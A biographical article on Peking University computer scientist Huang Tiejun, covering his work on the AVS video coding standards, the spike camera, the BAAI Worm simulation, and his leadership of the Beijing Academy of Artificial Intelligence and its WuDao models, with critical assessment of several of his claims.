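# Huang Tiejun: Peking University computer scientist and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

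## Education, Peking University and China's video coding standards

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born November 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Peking University's School of Computer Science and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI is a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018 with support from the Beijing city and Haidian district governments.

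- 1988–1998: studies in Wuhan, from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate.
- 1999–2005: works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. In 2002 he helps to found the working group behind AVS (Audio Video coding Standard), China's own family of video and audio compression standards.
- 2006 or 2007: moves to Peking University.
- 2010s: takes up machines modelled on the brain, among them the spike camera, whose pixels each emit a pulse whenever they have gathered a fixed amount of light.
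- November 2018: becomes the first dean (院长) of BAAI, the head who runs it from day to day. He now holds the separate post of chairman (理事长), the head of its governing council. BAAI went on to build large models, which are neural networks with very many adjustable weights, trained on very large data and usable for many tasks.
- 2021: publishes a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks. Huang's own definition also requires self-awareness.

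### Education and university posts

Huang earned a bachelor's degree in computer applications (1988–1992) and a master's in industrial automation (1992–1995) at what is now Wuhan University of Technology. He then moved to Huazhong University of Science and Technology, also in Wuhan, for a doctorate in pattern recognition, the use of computers to sort images and other signals into categories. He finished it in 1998, according to Peking University's biography *Tiejun Huang*.

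From 1999 to 2001 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He then moved to the Academy's graduate school, where he became director of a digital media research centre and worked mostly on the China–US Million Book Project, a digital library. These details come from *HUANG Tiejun*, a Peking University CV from about 2013.

Peking University dates his arrival there to 2006 in that CV and to 1 June 2007 in a later profile, *Huang, Tiejun*. He became a full professor in 2009 and spent February to August 2011 visiting Bernd Girod's video group at Stanford. He directs the university's Digital Media Research Institute. Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* that he was head of the university's computer science department when he took the BAAI job.

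Huang won a grant from the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars in 2014 and a Chang Jiang professorship, a Ministry of Education title for leading academics, in 2015. He was selected for the state's Ten Thousand Talents Program in 2018. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence both made him a fellow in 2019, and the China Society of Image and Graphics did so in 2021.

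### How video compression works

A video coding standard is a public specification of how devices must decode compressed video, so that equipment from different makers works together. Makers can compress video however they like, as long as every conforming decoder can play the result.

Video needs compression because raw streams are large. A high-definition picture has 1920 × 1080 pixels. At 25 pictures a second and 12 bits a pixel, a common allowance for broadcast video, the raw stream is about 620 million bits a second. The major standards all reduce that figure in much the same way. One example is AVS2, the second generation of AVS, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2015) described as the working group was finishing it.

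The encoder first divides each picture into square blocks of up to 64 × 64 pixels, which it can divide further, and then predicts each block. The best source for the prediction is usually an earlier picture. The encoder searches that picture for the patch most like the current block and records only the shift between the two, called the motion vector. When no other picture helps, such as after a change of scene, the encoder extends neighbouring pixels of the same picture into the block. AVS2 does this along one of 30 directions or in one of three smoother patterns.

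Because predictions are imperfect, the encoder subtracts the predicted block from the real one and keeps the difference, called the residual. A transform then rewrites the residual as a sum of wave patterns running from coarse to fine. Most of the content tends to be in a few of the coarse patterns. The encoder then quantises each pattern's coefficient c by dividing it by a step size Δ and rounding, and the decoder multiplies the rounded value by Δ.

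q = round(c / Δ), then c′ = q × Δ

With a quantization step of 10, a coefficient of 47 is stored as 5 and decoded as 50, while a coefficient of 3 becomes 0 and is lost. Most of the loss of quality happens at this stage, and a larger step makes the file smaller but the picture worse. Finally, entropy coding gives short codes to likely values and long codes to rare ones, without losing any information.

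The encoder also decodes its own output and predicts from those decoded pictures rather than the originals, because the viewer's device has only the decoded ones.

### AVS and Huang's place in it

China wanted its own standard mainly because of patent fees. Its factories made VCD and DVD players quickly and cheaply, but foreign companies held the patents on the technology inside. Fees ran as high as $25 per DVD device, according to Peking University's *In Setting the National Video Standard, Ma Siwei Goes the Whole Way* (2026), a profile of one of the engineers who built AVS. This is the AVS side's account, though a consistent one. *AVS* (Gao, 2005), presented at a United Nations telecommunications workshop in Geneva, described the project as an "open and cost-efficient" national standard.

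The speaker in Geneva was Gao Wen, who chairs the AVS working group. In 2005 he was at the Institute of Computing Technology, where Huang had been a postdoc. Both men then moved to Peking University. Ma and colleagues put the group's start in March 2002, while the ministry in charge approved it that June, according to *History and Recent Developments of AVS Video Coding Standards*.

Huang co-founded the AVS Working Group and has been its secretary-general since 2002. Under the group's rules, the ministry approves the leader, who appoints the secretary-general to handle general management. Members make the technical decisions. They have one vote each, and a resolution needs a two-thirds majority of those attending. Huang's title therefore indicates that he organises AVS under Gao, but it isn't evidence of who invented the technology. He also headed China's delegation to MPEG, the international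 group whose standards AVS was meant to compete with.

Huang seems to have played only a small part in the patent licensing. The AVS Working Group's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy*, dated September 2004, requires a company that offers technology to commit in advance to licence terms: free of charge, through a shared patent pool, or on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, the usual formula in the industry. If two proposals are technically equal, the group considers their licence terms. According to the group's *Technical Subgroups*, a separate subgroup deals with patents and operates the pool; its chair in 2015 was Cliff Reader, an adjunct professor at Peking University. Huang did, however, co-write *IEEE Standards for Advanced Audio and Video Coding in Emerging Applications* (2014) with Gao and Reader, among others, which set out simple, inexpensive licensing as a deliberate aim.

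AVS became a national standard in 2006 but was not in widespread commercial use until 2012, after which adoption sped up. In February 2021, China Central Television began test broadcasts of an 8K channel, with sixteen times the pixels of high definition, using the third generation of the standard, AVS3. The European-based DVB project accepted AVS3 as one of its next-generation options in July 2022, according to the AVS Working Group's *Chronicles*. The group is now working on AVS4, which may use generative AI to rebuild pictures from short descriptions.

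### Coding the background once

Huang's own research in these years centred on surveillance video. In *IEEE 1857* (2013), Huang, Tian and Gao explained why. Compression standards had doubled in efficiency about once a decade, but according to a market forecast, surveillance video would grow more than fortyfold between 2010 and 2020. At the usual rate of improvement in compression, storage needs would still grow about twentyfold.

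Their solution relied on the fact that most surveillance cameras never move. The same road or lobby appears in the background of thousands of consecutive pictures, but an ordinary encoder makes poor use of this repetition. When a car drives off, for example, the patch of road it was hiding is missing from the previous picture. The encoder has nothing to copy, so it must use bits to encode that patch again, even though it has done so many times before.

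*Background-Modeling-Based Adaptive Prediction for Surveillance Video Coding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the remedy. The encoder averages 120 pictures, pixel by pixel. Moving cars and people mostly disappear from the average, which leaves an empty scene. The encoder stores this background picture at high quality and sends it to the decoder as a frame that is never displayed. It replaces the picture every 900 frames, which adds a negligible amount of data. Because the encoder averages original pictures rather than decoded ones, the background also avoids most of the damage from quantisation.

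Blocks that show only background are then easy, since the encoder can copy them from the background picture. Blocks on the edge of a moving object are harder. Part of such a block moves and part stands still, but the encoder has one motion vector for both. Call the moving pixels F and the still pixels B, and let W_F and W_B be the matching pixels in the patch under trial. If SAD is the sum of absolute differences between two sets of pixels, then

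min [SAD(F − W_F) + SAD(B − W_B)] ≥ min SAD(F − W_F) + min SAD(B − W_B)

The left side uses a single shift for both parts, while the right side uses the best shift for each, and the difference between the two sides is waste. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by subtracting the background from both the current block and the earlier picture before searching for a shift. This brings the still pixels close to zero in both, so the encoder can choose a shift that matches the car's motion.

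Subtracting the background is counterproductive for a block that lies wholly inside a moving object, because it only adds the pattern of the hidden background to the block. The encoder therefore first counts the background pixels in each block and classifies it as background, foreground or mixed, with cut-offs at 5/64 and 50/64 of the block. It uses ordinary prediction for foreground blocks. For the other two classes, it works out how many bits each permitted method would need and how much quality it would lose, then uses the method with the best balance of the two.

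The tests used eight sequences from fixed cameras, each 1,920 frames long, and compared the new method mainly with H.264, the international standard of 2003. At equal picture quality, the new method needed 50% to 55% fewer bits on average, depending on picture size and frame structure, but encoding took 5% to 7% longer. A fairer comparison is with a version of H.264 that periodically codes one frame at high quality and uses it as a long-term reference for the frames that follow. The new method still saved 42% to 47% over that version, so a high-quality reference frame alone explains only a small part of the gain. Two of the scenes, a crossroads and a bridge, appear at both picture sizes, so the eight sequences show at most six different scenes. On four crowded indoor videos, the saving over H.264 fell to between 22% and 28% because people constantly blocked the view, making it hard for the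 encoder to get a clean background.

The method was in the standards before that paper was published. AVS added a surveillance profile built on background modelling in July 2011. IEEE, the international engineers' association, set up a working group with members of the AVS group in 2012 and published their video standard as IEEE 1857 in June 2013. Gao also chaired that working group, and IEEE lists Huang as chair of its task force. AVS2 then adopted the background picture.

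AVS2's advantage over the newer international standard, HEVC (also of 2013), is less clear than Peking University suggests. In its profile of Huang, the university credits AVS2 with double the compression of HEVC on this material. The profile refers to Huang at one point as "the nominee", so the text was probably first written for an award application. Ma and colleagues, including Huang, measured a saving of 32.1% on surveillance and videoconference footage, or about 1.5 times HEVC's compression. On ordinary broadcast material, the two standards performed equally.

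IEEE 1857 was meant to help software track vehicles and people as well as to compress video. Once an encoder has separated the moving objects from the scene, it can label them for such software, and the standard has a place in the data stream for these labels and for the camera's position. Huang, Tian and Gao looked forward to cameras that would recognise people who kept returning to a scene and class each one as a safe resident or a suspect to check, but they did not discuss what could go wrong with this.

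### The national laboratory, the prizes and Huang's own share

Much of this work took place at a national engineering laboratory for video technology, a state-approved facility meant to turn research into products that industry can use. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, approved the laboratory in February 2009. It was Peking University's first national engineering laboratory, according to the university's *Institute of Digital Media* (2017). The university manages it, the telecommunications company Huawei takes part, and its work includes algorithms, patents, standards and chip designs. Construction finished in 2013. In 2021 the commission upgraded it to a national engineering research centre, and it took the name National Engineering Research Center for Video and Visual Technology.

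Gao directs the centre, NERCVT, where Huang has been a deputy director since 2009. The centre's page lists Huang as one of three deputies, and his university biography gives his title as executive deputy director.

Huang's individual contribution is hard to separate from so much shared work. In 2020 the university nominated the AVS2 video standard for a national award. Peking University's *推荐 2020 年中国标准创新贡献奖公示* (2020) ranks fifteen people from ten organisations, including Samsung's Beijing research arm and Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, with Gao first and Huang second. Huang's role looks more modest in the technical proposals that Ma and colleagues cite for AVS2. His name is on two of them, both about estimating values that fall between pixels, and four other people wrote the one on background coding.

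Others contributed to the work on surveillance video too, although Peking University credits Huang with proposing the framework. Zhang and colleagues traced background prediction to a 1984 videoconferencing standard, and their own group's first version, from 2010, lists Gao as an author but not Huang. Huang probably led and refined a line of work that others had started, then saw it through to standardization.

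Two of his three national prizes were second prizes of the National Science and Technology Progress Award. He was listed fourth for the 2010 prize and second for the 2012 prize. His CV links one to the Million Book Project and the other to AVS but does not specify which. It is more likely that the 2010 prize was for the book project and the 2012 prize was for AVS, which would place him directly behind Gao on the AVS list, as he was in the 2020 nomination.

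The third, a second prize of the National Technological Invention Award for 2017, is the only one that lists him first. His biography omits the project's title, but the work was almost certainly in video and vision, because Peking University announced at the time that it had led only one winning project in that class that year, and NERCVT counts one such prize among its own since 2009. The higher award, a first prize for invention in the 2020 round, went to a project Gao led on ultra-high-definition coding.

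## A camera and a research programme modelled on the brain

In his work on video standards, Huang tried to compress the pictures that cameras produce. In the 2010s he began to question whether cameras should record pictures at all. He wrote in 北大国发院's *数智跃迁与经济转型* (2026), a collection of talks from Peking University's National School of Development, that cameras have recorded still images since 1839, but the eye has no shutter and sends the brain a stream of nerve pulses. His group built a sensor that works more like the eye. He now presents it as the first of three examples of a general method, which is to copy the structure of a nervous system, train the copy, and leave the explanation for later.

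### How the spike camera works

Each pixel in a spike camera builds up charge as light falls on it, faster in brighter light. When the charge reaches a fixed threshold, the pixel emits a pulse, or spike, and starts again from zero. The chip checks every pixel at regular intervals and records a 1 if the pixel has fired since the last check and a 0 if it hasn't, which produces a long string of ones and zeros for each pixel.

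Software recovers the brightness from the gaps between the ones. If the light I is steady over a gap of length Δt, and φ is the threshold, then

I × Δt = φ, so I = φ / Δt

*1000× Faster Camera and Machine Vision with Ordinary Devices* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with 400 × 250 pixels. The chip reads one row every 100 nanoseconds, so it reads all 250 rows in 25 microseconds, or 40,000 times a second. A pixel that fires at every fourth readout has an interval of 100 microseconds between spikes. If the light doubles, the interval halves to 50 microseconds. If the light doubles again, the pixel fires at every readout, which is its maximum rate because the circuit can record only one spike between readouts.

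A single interval gives only a rough measure of brightness because it is always a whole number of readouts. A bright pixel can register as full brightness, a half, a third or a quarter, with nothing in between. Counting the spikes over a longer window gives finer shades. A window of 400 readouts allows 401 levels, but it lasts 10 milliseconds and blurs anything that moves in that time. Huang and his co-authors used the interval method for fast scenes and the counting method for still ones.

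An ordinary camera taking 30 pictures a second with an exposure of 3 milliseconds records nothing for the other 30 milliseconds of each cycle, and it smears whatever moves while the shutter is open. Event cameras, which are also modelled on the retina, avoid this because each pixel sends data independently, but only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. This is efficient, since a still wall produces almost no data, but the output doesn't directly show how bright the wall is. A spike camera keeps measuring the wall, so software can build a full picture for any moment.

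The drawback is the volume of data. At one bit per pixel per readout, the chip produces 4 billion bits a second, more than six times the rate of raw high-definition video at 25 frames a second, even though it has only about a twentieth as many pixels.

### Ball, fan and laser

The "1000×" in the title compares the chip with human vision and consumer cameras, which capture tens of pictures a second. Specialised high-speed cameras already reached tens of thousands, as Huang and colleagues acknowledged. They argued mainly that theirs cost less, since high-speed cameras need expensive sensors and shutters, while theirs is made with ordinary chip manufacturing and draws about 0.37 watts.

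In the first demonstration, a machine fired a table tennis ball at about 100 km/h towards a white line, and the camera had to show whether it landed in or out. The camera recorded the landing in 170 frames over roughly 4 milliseconds, with the ball moving about 0.7 millimetres between frames. A camera taking 30 frames a second would probably have missed the bounce, because the ball would have travelled more than 90 centimetres between frames. This camera recorded the contact itself, whereas line-calling systems in professional sport generally calculate the landing point from the ball's path.

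In the second, harder demonstration, the team stuck the letters P, K and U to the blades of a fan turning at 2,400 revolutions a minute, and a laser had to hit a patch of photographic paper above a chosen letter. The letters were 0.75 metres from the camera and moved at about 30 metres a second.

To keep up, the team used a spiking neural network, whose units accumulate input and fire at a threshold, much as the pixels do. The network can take in spikes directly, without first turning them into 40,000 pictures a second. Its first stage removes the background by imitating a synapse (the junction between two neurons) whose supply of chemical transmitter runs down with use and then recovers. A still part of the scene produces evenly spaced spikes, and the synapse's response to them soon levels off. A moving object changes the spacing, which disturbs the response, and the network passes on only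 the spikes that cause this disturbance. Later stages group neighbouring active units into objects, track them, predict where they will be next and identify the letter. The laser fired 64 pulses and hit the K.

In the accuracy tests the network detected every object and scored 96.3% on a standard measure of tracking, with 23 false detections, 23 misses and no mix-ups between objects. It ran at 20,811 steps a second, about half the camera's readout rate of 40,000. That speed is hard to reconcile with the claim elsewhere in the paper that ordinary processors handled the full rate in real time.

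From the fan test, Huang and his co-authors concluded that the system could detect, track and recognise an object at Mach 100 within a kilometre. This is the paper's boldest figure, and it deserves less weight. They are right that a distant object crosses the view more slowly, but an object a kilometre away also looks about 1,300 times smaller than it does at 0.75 metres. On a sensor 400 pixels wide, most things would shrink to less than a pixel.

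The evidence on picture quality is weak too. The team split the same view between a spike camera and a conventional one, then scored the images for contrast and for a statistical measure of information. For moving scenes, the spike camera scored about 1% higher on contrast and 11% to 14% higher on information. Neither score compares the image with a known correct one, and noise can raise both. The counting method also scored higher than the interval method on moving scenes, even though the team found that counting blurred them.

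The camera is also limited in dim light, because circuitry takes up most of each pixel and leaves under 14% of its area to collect light. In a dark part of the scene, a pixel may need hundreds of readouts to produce one spike, and stray current in the sensor then has a greater effect. *Seeing the Unseen in Low-light Spike Streams* (2025) is devoted to reconstruction in these conditions.

Another recent line of work adds colour. Spike cameras usually get it from a grid of colour filters over the sensor, according to *High-Speed Full-Color HDR Imaging via Unwrapping Modulo-Encoded Spike Streams* (2026). The paper also reports that the sensors are typically read out 20,000 times a second or more, fast enough that a pixel rarely fires twice between readouts. Huang seems to have stayed active in this area. *MADSNet* (2026), another paper on image reconstruction, cites a 2025 paper on colour spike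 cameras that he probably co-wrote, along with earlier ones on motion estimation and tracking.

Huang and his co-authors suggested using the chip in mobile phones and surveillance, including for face and palm-print recognition, but named no product that used it. A year later, *SpikeCV* (2023) offered open-source software, datasets and camera interfaces, partly because newcomers still found the technology hard to use.

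### Build first, understand later

The camera is part of a larger programme. *Research on multimedia technology 2015* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) surveyed attempts to reach brain-level intelligence by imitating the brain's structure and the way it processes information. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) covered the hardware. For decades researchers had run neural networks on conventional computers because they lacked devices that behave like neurons. Huang's brain-like machine (类脑机) would copy the nervous system in its physical structure and have sensors and a body. He has called the approach "imitationalism".

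Huang rejects the assumption, present at the founding of the field, that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, held that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Huang thinks the field lost nearly half its history to this assumption, because nobody yet understands intelligence and building it doesn't require that understanding. He extends the argument to AGI, which he expects around 2045.

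His favourite precedent is the aeroplane. In his 2026 essay he argues that the Wright brothers flew without a theory of aerodynamics, and that the theory arrived only between 1939 and 1946. This is poor history, because the Wrights tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel before they flew, and mathematicians had worked out the basic theory of lift within a few years of the first flight. Engineers do often build things that work before anyone can fully explain them, but partial theory and careful measurement usually help.

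Huang described the two halves of his method in a speech in June 2026, reported in 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). The first is "structure determines function", a principle he takes from biology. DNA lays down an animal's body and brain, which determine what it can do. The second is "function shapes structure". The environment shapes a species over generations, and experience adjusts an animal's synapses during its life. In a large model, the structure is the Transformer, the network design behind most current systems, and training on data adjusts the connections. He expects further progress to need both better structures than the Transformer and more realistic experience to train on.

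The spike camera only partly tests this idea. It copies one rule, accumulate and fire, and leaves out the layers of connected cells that process signals in a real retina. Nothing in the pixel is trained, and its designers understood how it worked. The camera shows that borrowing from biology can be useful, but not that engineers can build something without understanding how it works. Huang's second and third examples are large models and a worm.

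### The digital worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but the map doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next. Those strengths are very hard to measure, and Huang adds that a measurement would capture only one moment. The worm is therefore a good test of his method.

Huang says a team at BAAI began a digital version in 2021 and finished it in June 2022. *Nature Computational Science* published the work in December 2024, with Huang as the last of nine authors. The model, BAAI Worm, runs in a loop. The smell of food in a simulated liquid stimulates the sensory neurons, the network drives 96 muscles, and the body pushes against the liquid and moves to where the smell is stronger or weaker. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) pointed out in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors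 to whole-brain dynamics* that earlier simulations from the OpenWorm project ran mostly in one direction, from neurons to body.

Accounts of the training differ. Huang compares it to training a large model, saying the team let the worm move about in its liquid, collected data and trained the network on them. According to *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a summary from Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center, the team repeatedly adjusted connection weights and delays until the network's electrical properties matched those observed in real worms. The difference matters because a model fitted to recordings of neurons is more closely tied to biology than one trained only to swim.

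Huang claims that the finished simulated worm behaves very much like a real one, and that nobody has explained why. The published measurements support a narrower claim. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of attempts to simulate nervous systems, the model reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag path towards food. The team checked single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five representative neurons and filled in the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

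The team measured how closely the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together across the whole network, and compared the results with images of activity in living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so the typical gap of about 0.28 indicates a real but loose resemblance. Because the team had tuned the network to reproduce recorded activity, the error probably shows how well the model fits rather than how well it predicts.

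The model also almost certainly has only 136 neurons, not the full 302 that the National Biomedical Imaging Center credits it with. The lower figure comes from Bossard and his co-authors, who concluded that the model was not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. Several of the model's own creators have since used the same figure.

A deeper objection is that similar behaviour does not show a similar mechanism. Many different sets of connection strengths could steer a simulated body towards food, and a good training method will find one of them whether or not the worm uses it. In an extreme case, the worm's wiring diagram can drive a simulated fly, which walks realistically once a trained network translates the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Worms have no legs, so the realism comes from the training and is not evidence of how either animal works.

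An experiment on BAAI Worm partly answers this. When its creators removed the connections between neurons, or the branches that carry signals along each cell, activity across the network broke down and the simulated worm swam forward less well. The model's swimming therefore depends on its circuit. But damage to almost any tuned network would have a similar effect, so the test can't show that a living worm works the same way.

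Several of the model's creators came closest to a fuller reply in a paper about robots, *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team fed camera images into the worm circuit's 15 sensory neurons and used its 80 motor neurons to control a robot arm. They kept the circuit's connection strengths fixed and trained only the parts that linked it to the camera and the arm.

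The system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a real arm pushing a cup, and in 15 or 16 of 20 when the team added image noise, changed the lighting or background, or moved the objects. When they replaced the worm circuit with one of several standard artificial networks, the success rate under these disturbances never exceeded 45%.

This is decent evidence that not just any network could do the circuit's job, but weaker evidence about the worm. Qian and colleagues tested only one task on the real robot, and the replacement networks differed from the circuit in their neurons as well as their wiring. It would have been more informative to keep the same detailed neurons and scramble the connections between them. Even if the original circuit clearly did better in that test, the result would show that the circuit is useful, not that its fitted connection strengths match those of a living animal.

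Huang could accept most of this, since his argument is about what engineers can build. But he also takes the worm as a sign that technology can reproduce the functions of life one by one, from simple movement up to advanced intelligence, and one behaviour from 136 neurons is weak evidence for that.

### Faster eyes for models of the physical world

Huang returned to the camera in the June 2026 speech. BAAI was then developing a world model, a system meant to predict the next state of a physical scene as a language model predicts the next piece of text. He argued that such a model first needs light, and that ordinary images and video are too slow a source. 环球网 reported that he wanted the model to cover flowing water, burning fire, objects deforming and shattering, and even nuclear reactions and molecular interactions.

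The case for some of these is good. Glass can shatter in the 33 milliseconds between two video frames, and a model given only images of the whole pane and the fragments has to infer what happened in between. A spike camera would take more than 1,300 readouts in that time. Huang also argued that the camera's measurements let a computer process only the points where light changes. That requires a filter like the one in the fan experiment, because the pixels keep firing even when the scene is still.

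A faster camera doesn't help with everything on his list, however. It can't see molecules, and much of what a world model has to learn, such as how people open doors or pick things up, is slow enough for ordinary video. Ordinary video is also abundant, while the eight recordings in the dataset from the 2022 camera paper last seven seconds in total. The proposal needs a direct test that trains the same model on spike recordings and on ordinary video of the same events, then compares how well it predicts what happens next.

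## Building and leading the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The world model that Huang wants to train on faster images is a project of BAAI, which he ran for roughly its first five years. BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing, which China's science minister and the city's mayor attended. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the founders were the city's Science and Technology Commission and Haidian District, home to Peking University and Tsinghua University. Deng noted that the city had already opened similar institutes for brain research and quantum information.

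The university's announcement gave no reason for Huang's appointment as dean. He headed its computer science department, but his years with AVS were probably just as relevant. Since 2002 he had been persuading universities and rival companies to work on shared technology, and BAAI needed someone to do much the same. Its early members included Peking University, Tsinghua, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Meituan and the computer vision company Megvii, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网).

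### Paying scientists who worked elsewhere

BAAI is what Chinese officials call a "new-type research and development institution" (新型研发机构). It had no students to teach, no need to make money and, unlike a state laboratory such as NERCVT, no host institution. In its first years, it mostly funded research by people who kept their jobs elsewhere. The city's Science and Technology Commission gave it 340 million yuan (about $50 million) for 2018 and 2019, while Haidian provided office space and help with recruitment.

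Huang presented the main scheme, the BAAI Scholars programme, in spring 2019. It funded leading scientists, project managers, established researchers and young scientists. Recipients chose their own technical approach and received the money as a lump sum, without having to justify each item in advance. Huang said the aim was to find the best people and let them spend the funds freely. BAAI planned to choose 100 scholars that year and had chosen 69 by the end of October, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

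Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and one of Huang's deputies at BAAI, introduced a second scheme, which set up joint laboratories with companies and universities. Unusually, whichever institution carried out the work kept the results, even though BAAI had paid for them. The first laboratory, with Megvii, released Objects365, a dataset for training image-recognition software. It contained more than 600,000 images in which people had marked 10 million objects of 365 kinds. Another laboratory, with the online retailer JD.com, worked on dialogue systems.

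This generosity makes BAAI's own contribution hard to measure. The city government counted more than 1,470 papers that BAAI had "assisted in publishing" in its first three years. Many of the authors had other employers and would presumably have written some of those papers anyway.

In May 2025 Huang told the *Beijing News* that BAAI's task was "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to a summary of the interview by his Peking University laboratory. He said it should produce original ideas rather than improve on other people's, and he wanted it to be the first stop for AI researchers starting a career in Beijing. Start-ups were a by-product, though the city was keener on them from the beginning. In 2019 its officials were already planning a BAAI industry fund to share the risks of new AI companies.

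### WuDao and its 1.75 trillion parameters

BAAI became widely known in 2021 for WuDao (悟道), a family of large models. The project began in September or October 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the language model that made very large networks a priority across the field. BAAI released WuDao 1.0 in March 2021 and WuDao 2.0 on 1 June.

Huang was dean at the time, but Tsinghua University credits Tang with leading the work. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Thompson, 2022), Tang said the team had more than 100 people. The team trained WuDao 2.0 on 4.9 terabytes of Chinese text, English text and images, and used one of China's Sunway supercomputers for the largest version. Tang described the first stage as following GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

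WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, or adjustable weights. Hua (2021) reported in *全球最大智能模型"悟道2.0"在京发布* that this was ten times as many as GPT-3 had and more than the 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch Transformer, the previous record holder. But the comparison with GPT-3 is misleading because the two models use their parameters differently.

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). WuDao 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its parts have many alternative versions, called experts, and a small network called a router picks one or a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but are not used for that token.

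Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* (2022), a project report from Tang's research group, gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the difference. The team started with a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. Suppose that each expert has e billion parameters and that all tokens share another s billion. If the original model was equivalent to the shared part plus one expert, then

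s + e = 4.8

s + 480e = 1,750

This gives e ≈ 3.6 and s ≈ 1.2. WuDao 2.0 would then use about 4.8 billion parameters per token with one expert, or 8.4 billion with two, while GPT-3 uses 175 billion. By that measure, GPT-3 was 20 to 36 times as large.

The idle experts are still useful, because different experts can specialise in different material and the model can store more without needing more computation for each token. But the total parameter count doesn't measure ability. Tang's own group acknowledged that mixture-of-experts models perform worse than dense models of the same total size. Tang also said that the team had run a model with 100 trillion parameters in June 2021, only to show that it could, and had stopped long before the model was fully trained.

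WuDao 2.0 could fairly be called the "world's largest" by parameter count, but there was little direct evidence that it was better than its American rivals. Tang said that the team's image system, CogView, clearly beat DALL-E on a standard score of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. The team never compared WuDao with GPT-3 on language because they couldn't get access to GPT-3.

### What became of the WuDao teams

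Tang's group soon changed course and in December 2021 began planning GLM-130B, a dense model with 130 billion parameters. It had less than a thirteenth as many parameters as WuDao 2.0 but, on the estimate above, used at least 15 times as many for each token. By July 2022, GLM-130B scored 0.9 percentage points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The group struggled to find computers to train the model, and reported that no organisation was willing to sponsor such a big project and let the researchers give the result away. In April 2022 the start-up Zhipu offered 96 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, and training took two months. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's account of BAAI, because a costly model that anyone can download is something a university can't afford and a company is reluctant to release. Tang still had a post at BAAI, yet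 the project report lists only Zhipu as its computing sponsor.

Zhipu is better described as a Tsinghua company, though it is often called a BAAI one. Researchers from Tang's group founded it in 2019, before WuDao existed. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed to GLM-130B. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, is connected to BAAI through its chief executive, Yang Zhilin. He had written the paper on GLM, the training method used in WuDao, with Tang and others. Zhang and Yang appeared at BAAI's 2024 conference with the heads of ModelBest and Baichuan, two other Chinese model developers, according to The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025), though appearing there does not show that a company came out of BAAI.

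"By-product" is therefore a reasonable word, although Huang can't take all the credit. BAAI gave some future founders a large project to work on when few people in China had trained models of that size. Tsinghua employed or taught many of them, and private investors funded their later work.

### Did Huang coin 大模型?

Huang says he coined 大模型, the usual Chinese term for a large model, in March 2021, when BAAI released WuDao 1.0. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the phrase joins the ordinary words for "large" and "model", and Chinese engineers had been comparing large and small models for years.

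Huang has a stronger claim to having helped make 大模型 the name for a whole category of models. In October 2021, *Science and Technology Daily*'s *同一模型完成多场景任务* explained that researchers in China used the term for what Stanford researchers had just named "foundation models". Huang was the article's main interviewee, but it did not credit him with the term. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, had also used it at the WuDao 2.0 launch that June. Most likely, BAAI as a whole popularised a phrase already in use.

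Huang made an early and clear case for large models. In the October interview he explained that companies had been training a separate small model for every task, and each one needed labelled data and much manual tuning by scarce specialists. A large model could learn from unlabelled data and then handle many tasks with little or no further training, so a small business could use it without hiring an AI team. The Stanford researchers had warned that flaws in such a model would spread to everything built on it, and Huang called this a problem for the whole field. He proposed better training data, more research into how the models work, and training on images and video as well as text. The first two proposals have held up well. He hoped the third would let different kinds of data correct each other's biases, which is doubtful when they all come from the same society.

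### From dean to chairman

Wang Zhongyuan, a former vice-president of technology at the video company Kuaishou, succeeded Huang as dean. labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan*, an unofficial profile, dates the change to February 2024. The source is weak, but the date is plausible because Wang spoke as head of BAAI at its conference that June. Some university pages still list Huang as dean.

The date Huang became chairman is less certain. Zhang Hongjiang still held the post in October 2021, and Huang most likely succeeded him around the time Wang became dean. Huang was still chairman in June 2026.

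In Chinese institutes of this type, the council usually sets the general direction, approves the budget and appoints the dean. The dean chooses projects, hires people and answers for the results. A chairman can influence all of this but doesn't run the laboratories, and needs the council's agreement for major decisions. BAAI's public events fit that division. At the first conference, in 2019, Zhang presided as chairman while Huang reported on the year's work. In 2026, Wang explained a new product to reporters, and Huang gave a closing speech about where the research should go in the long term.

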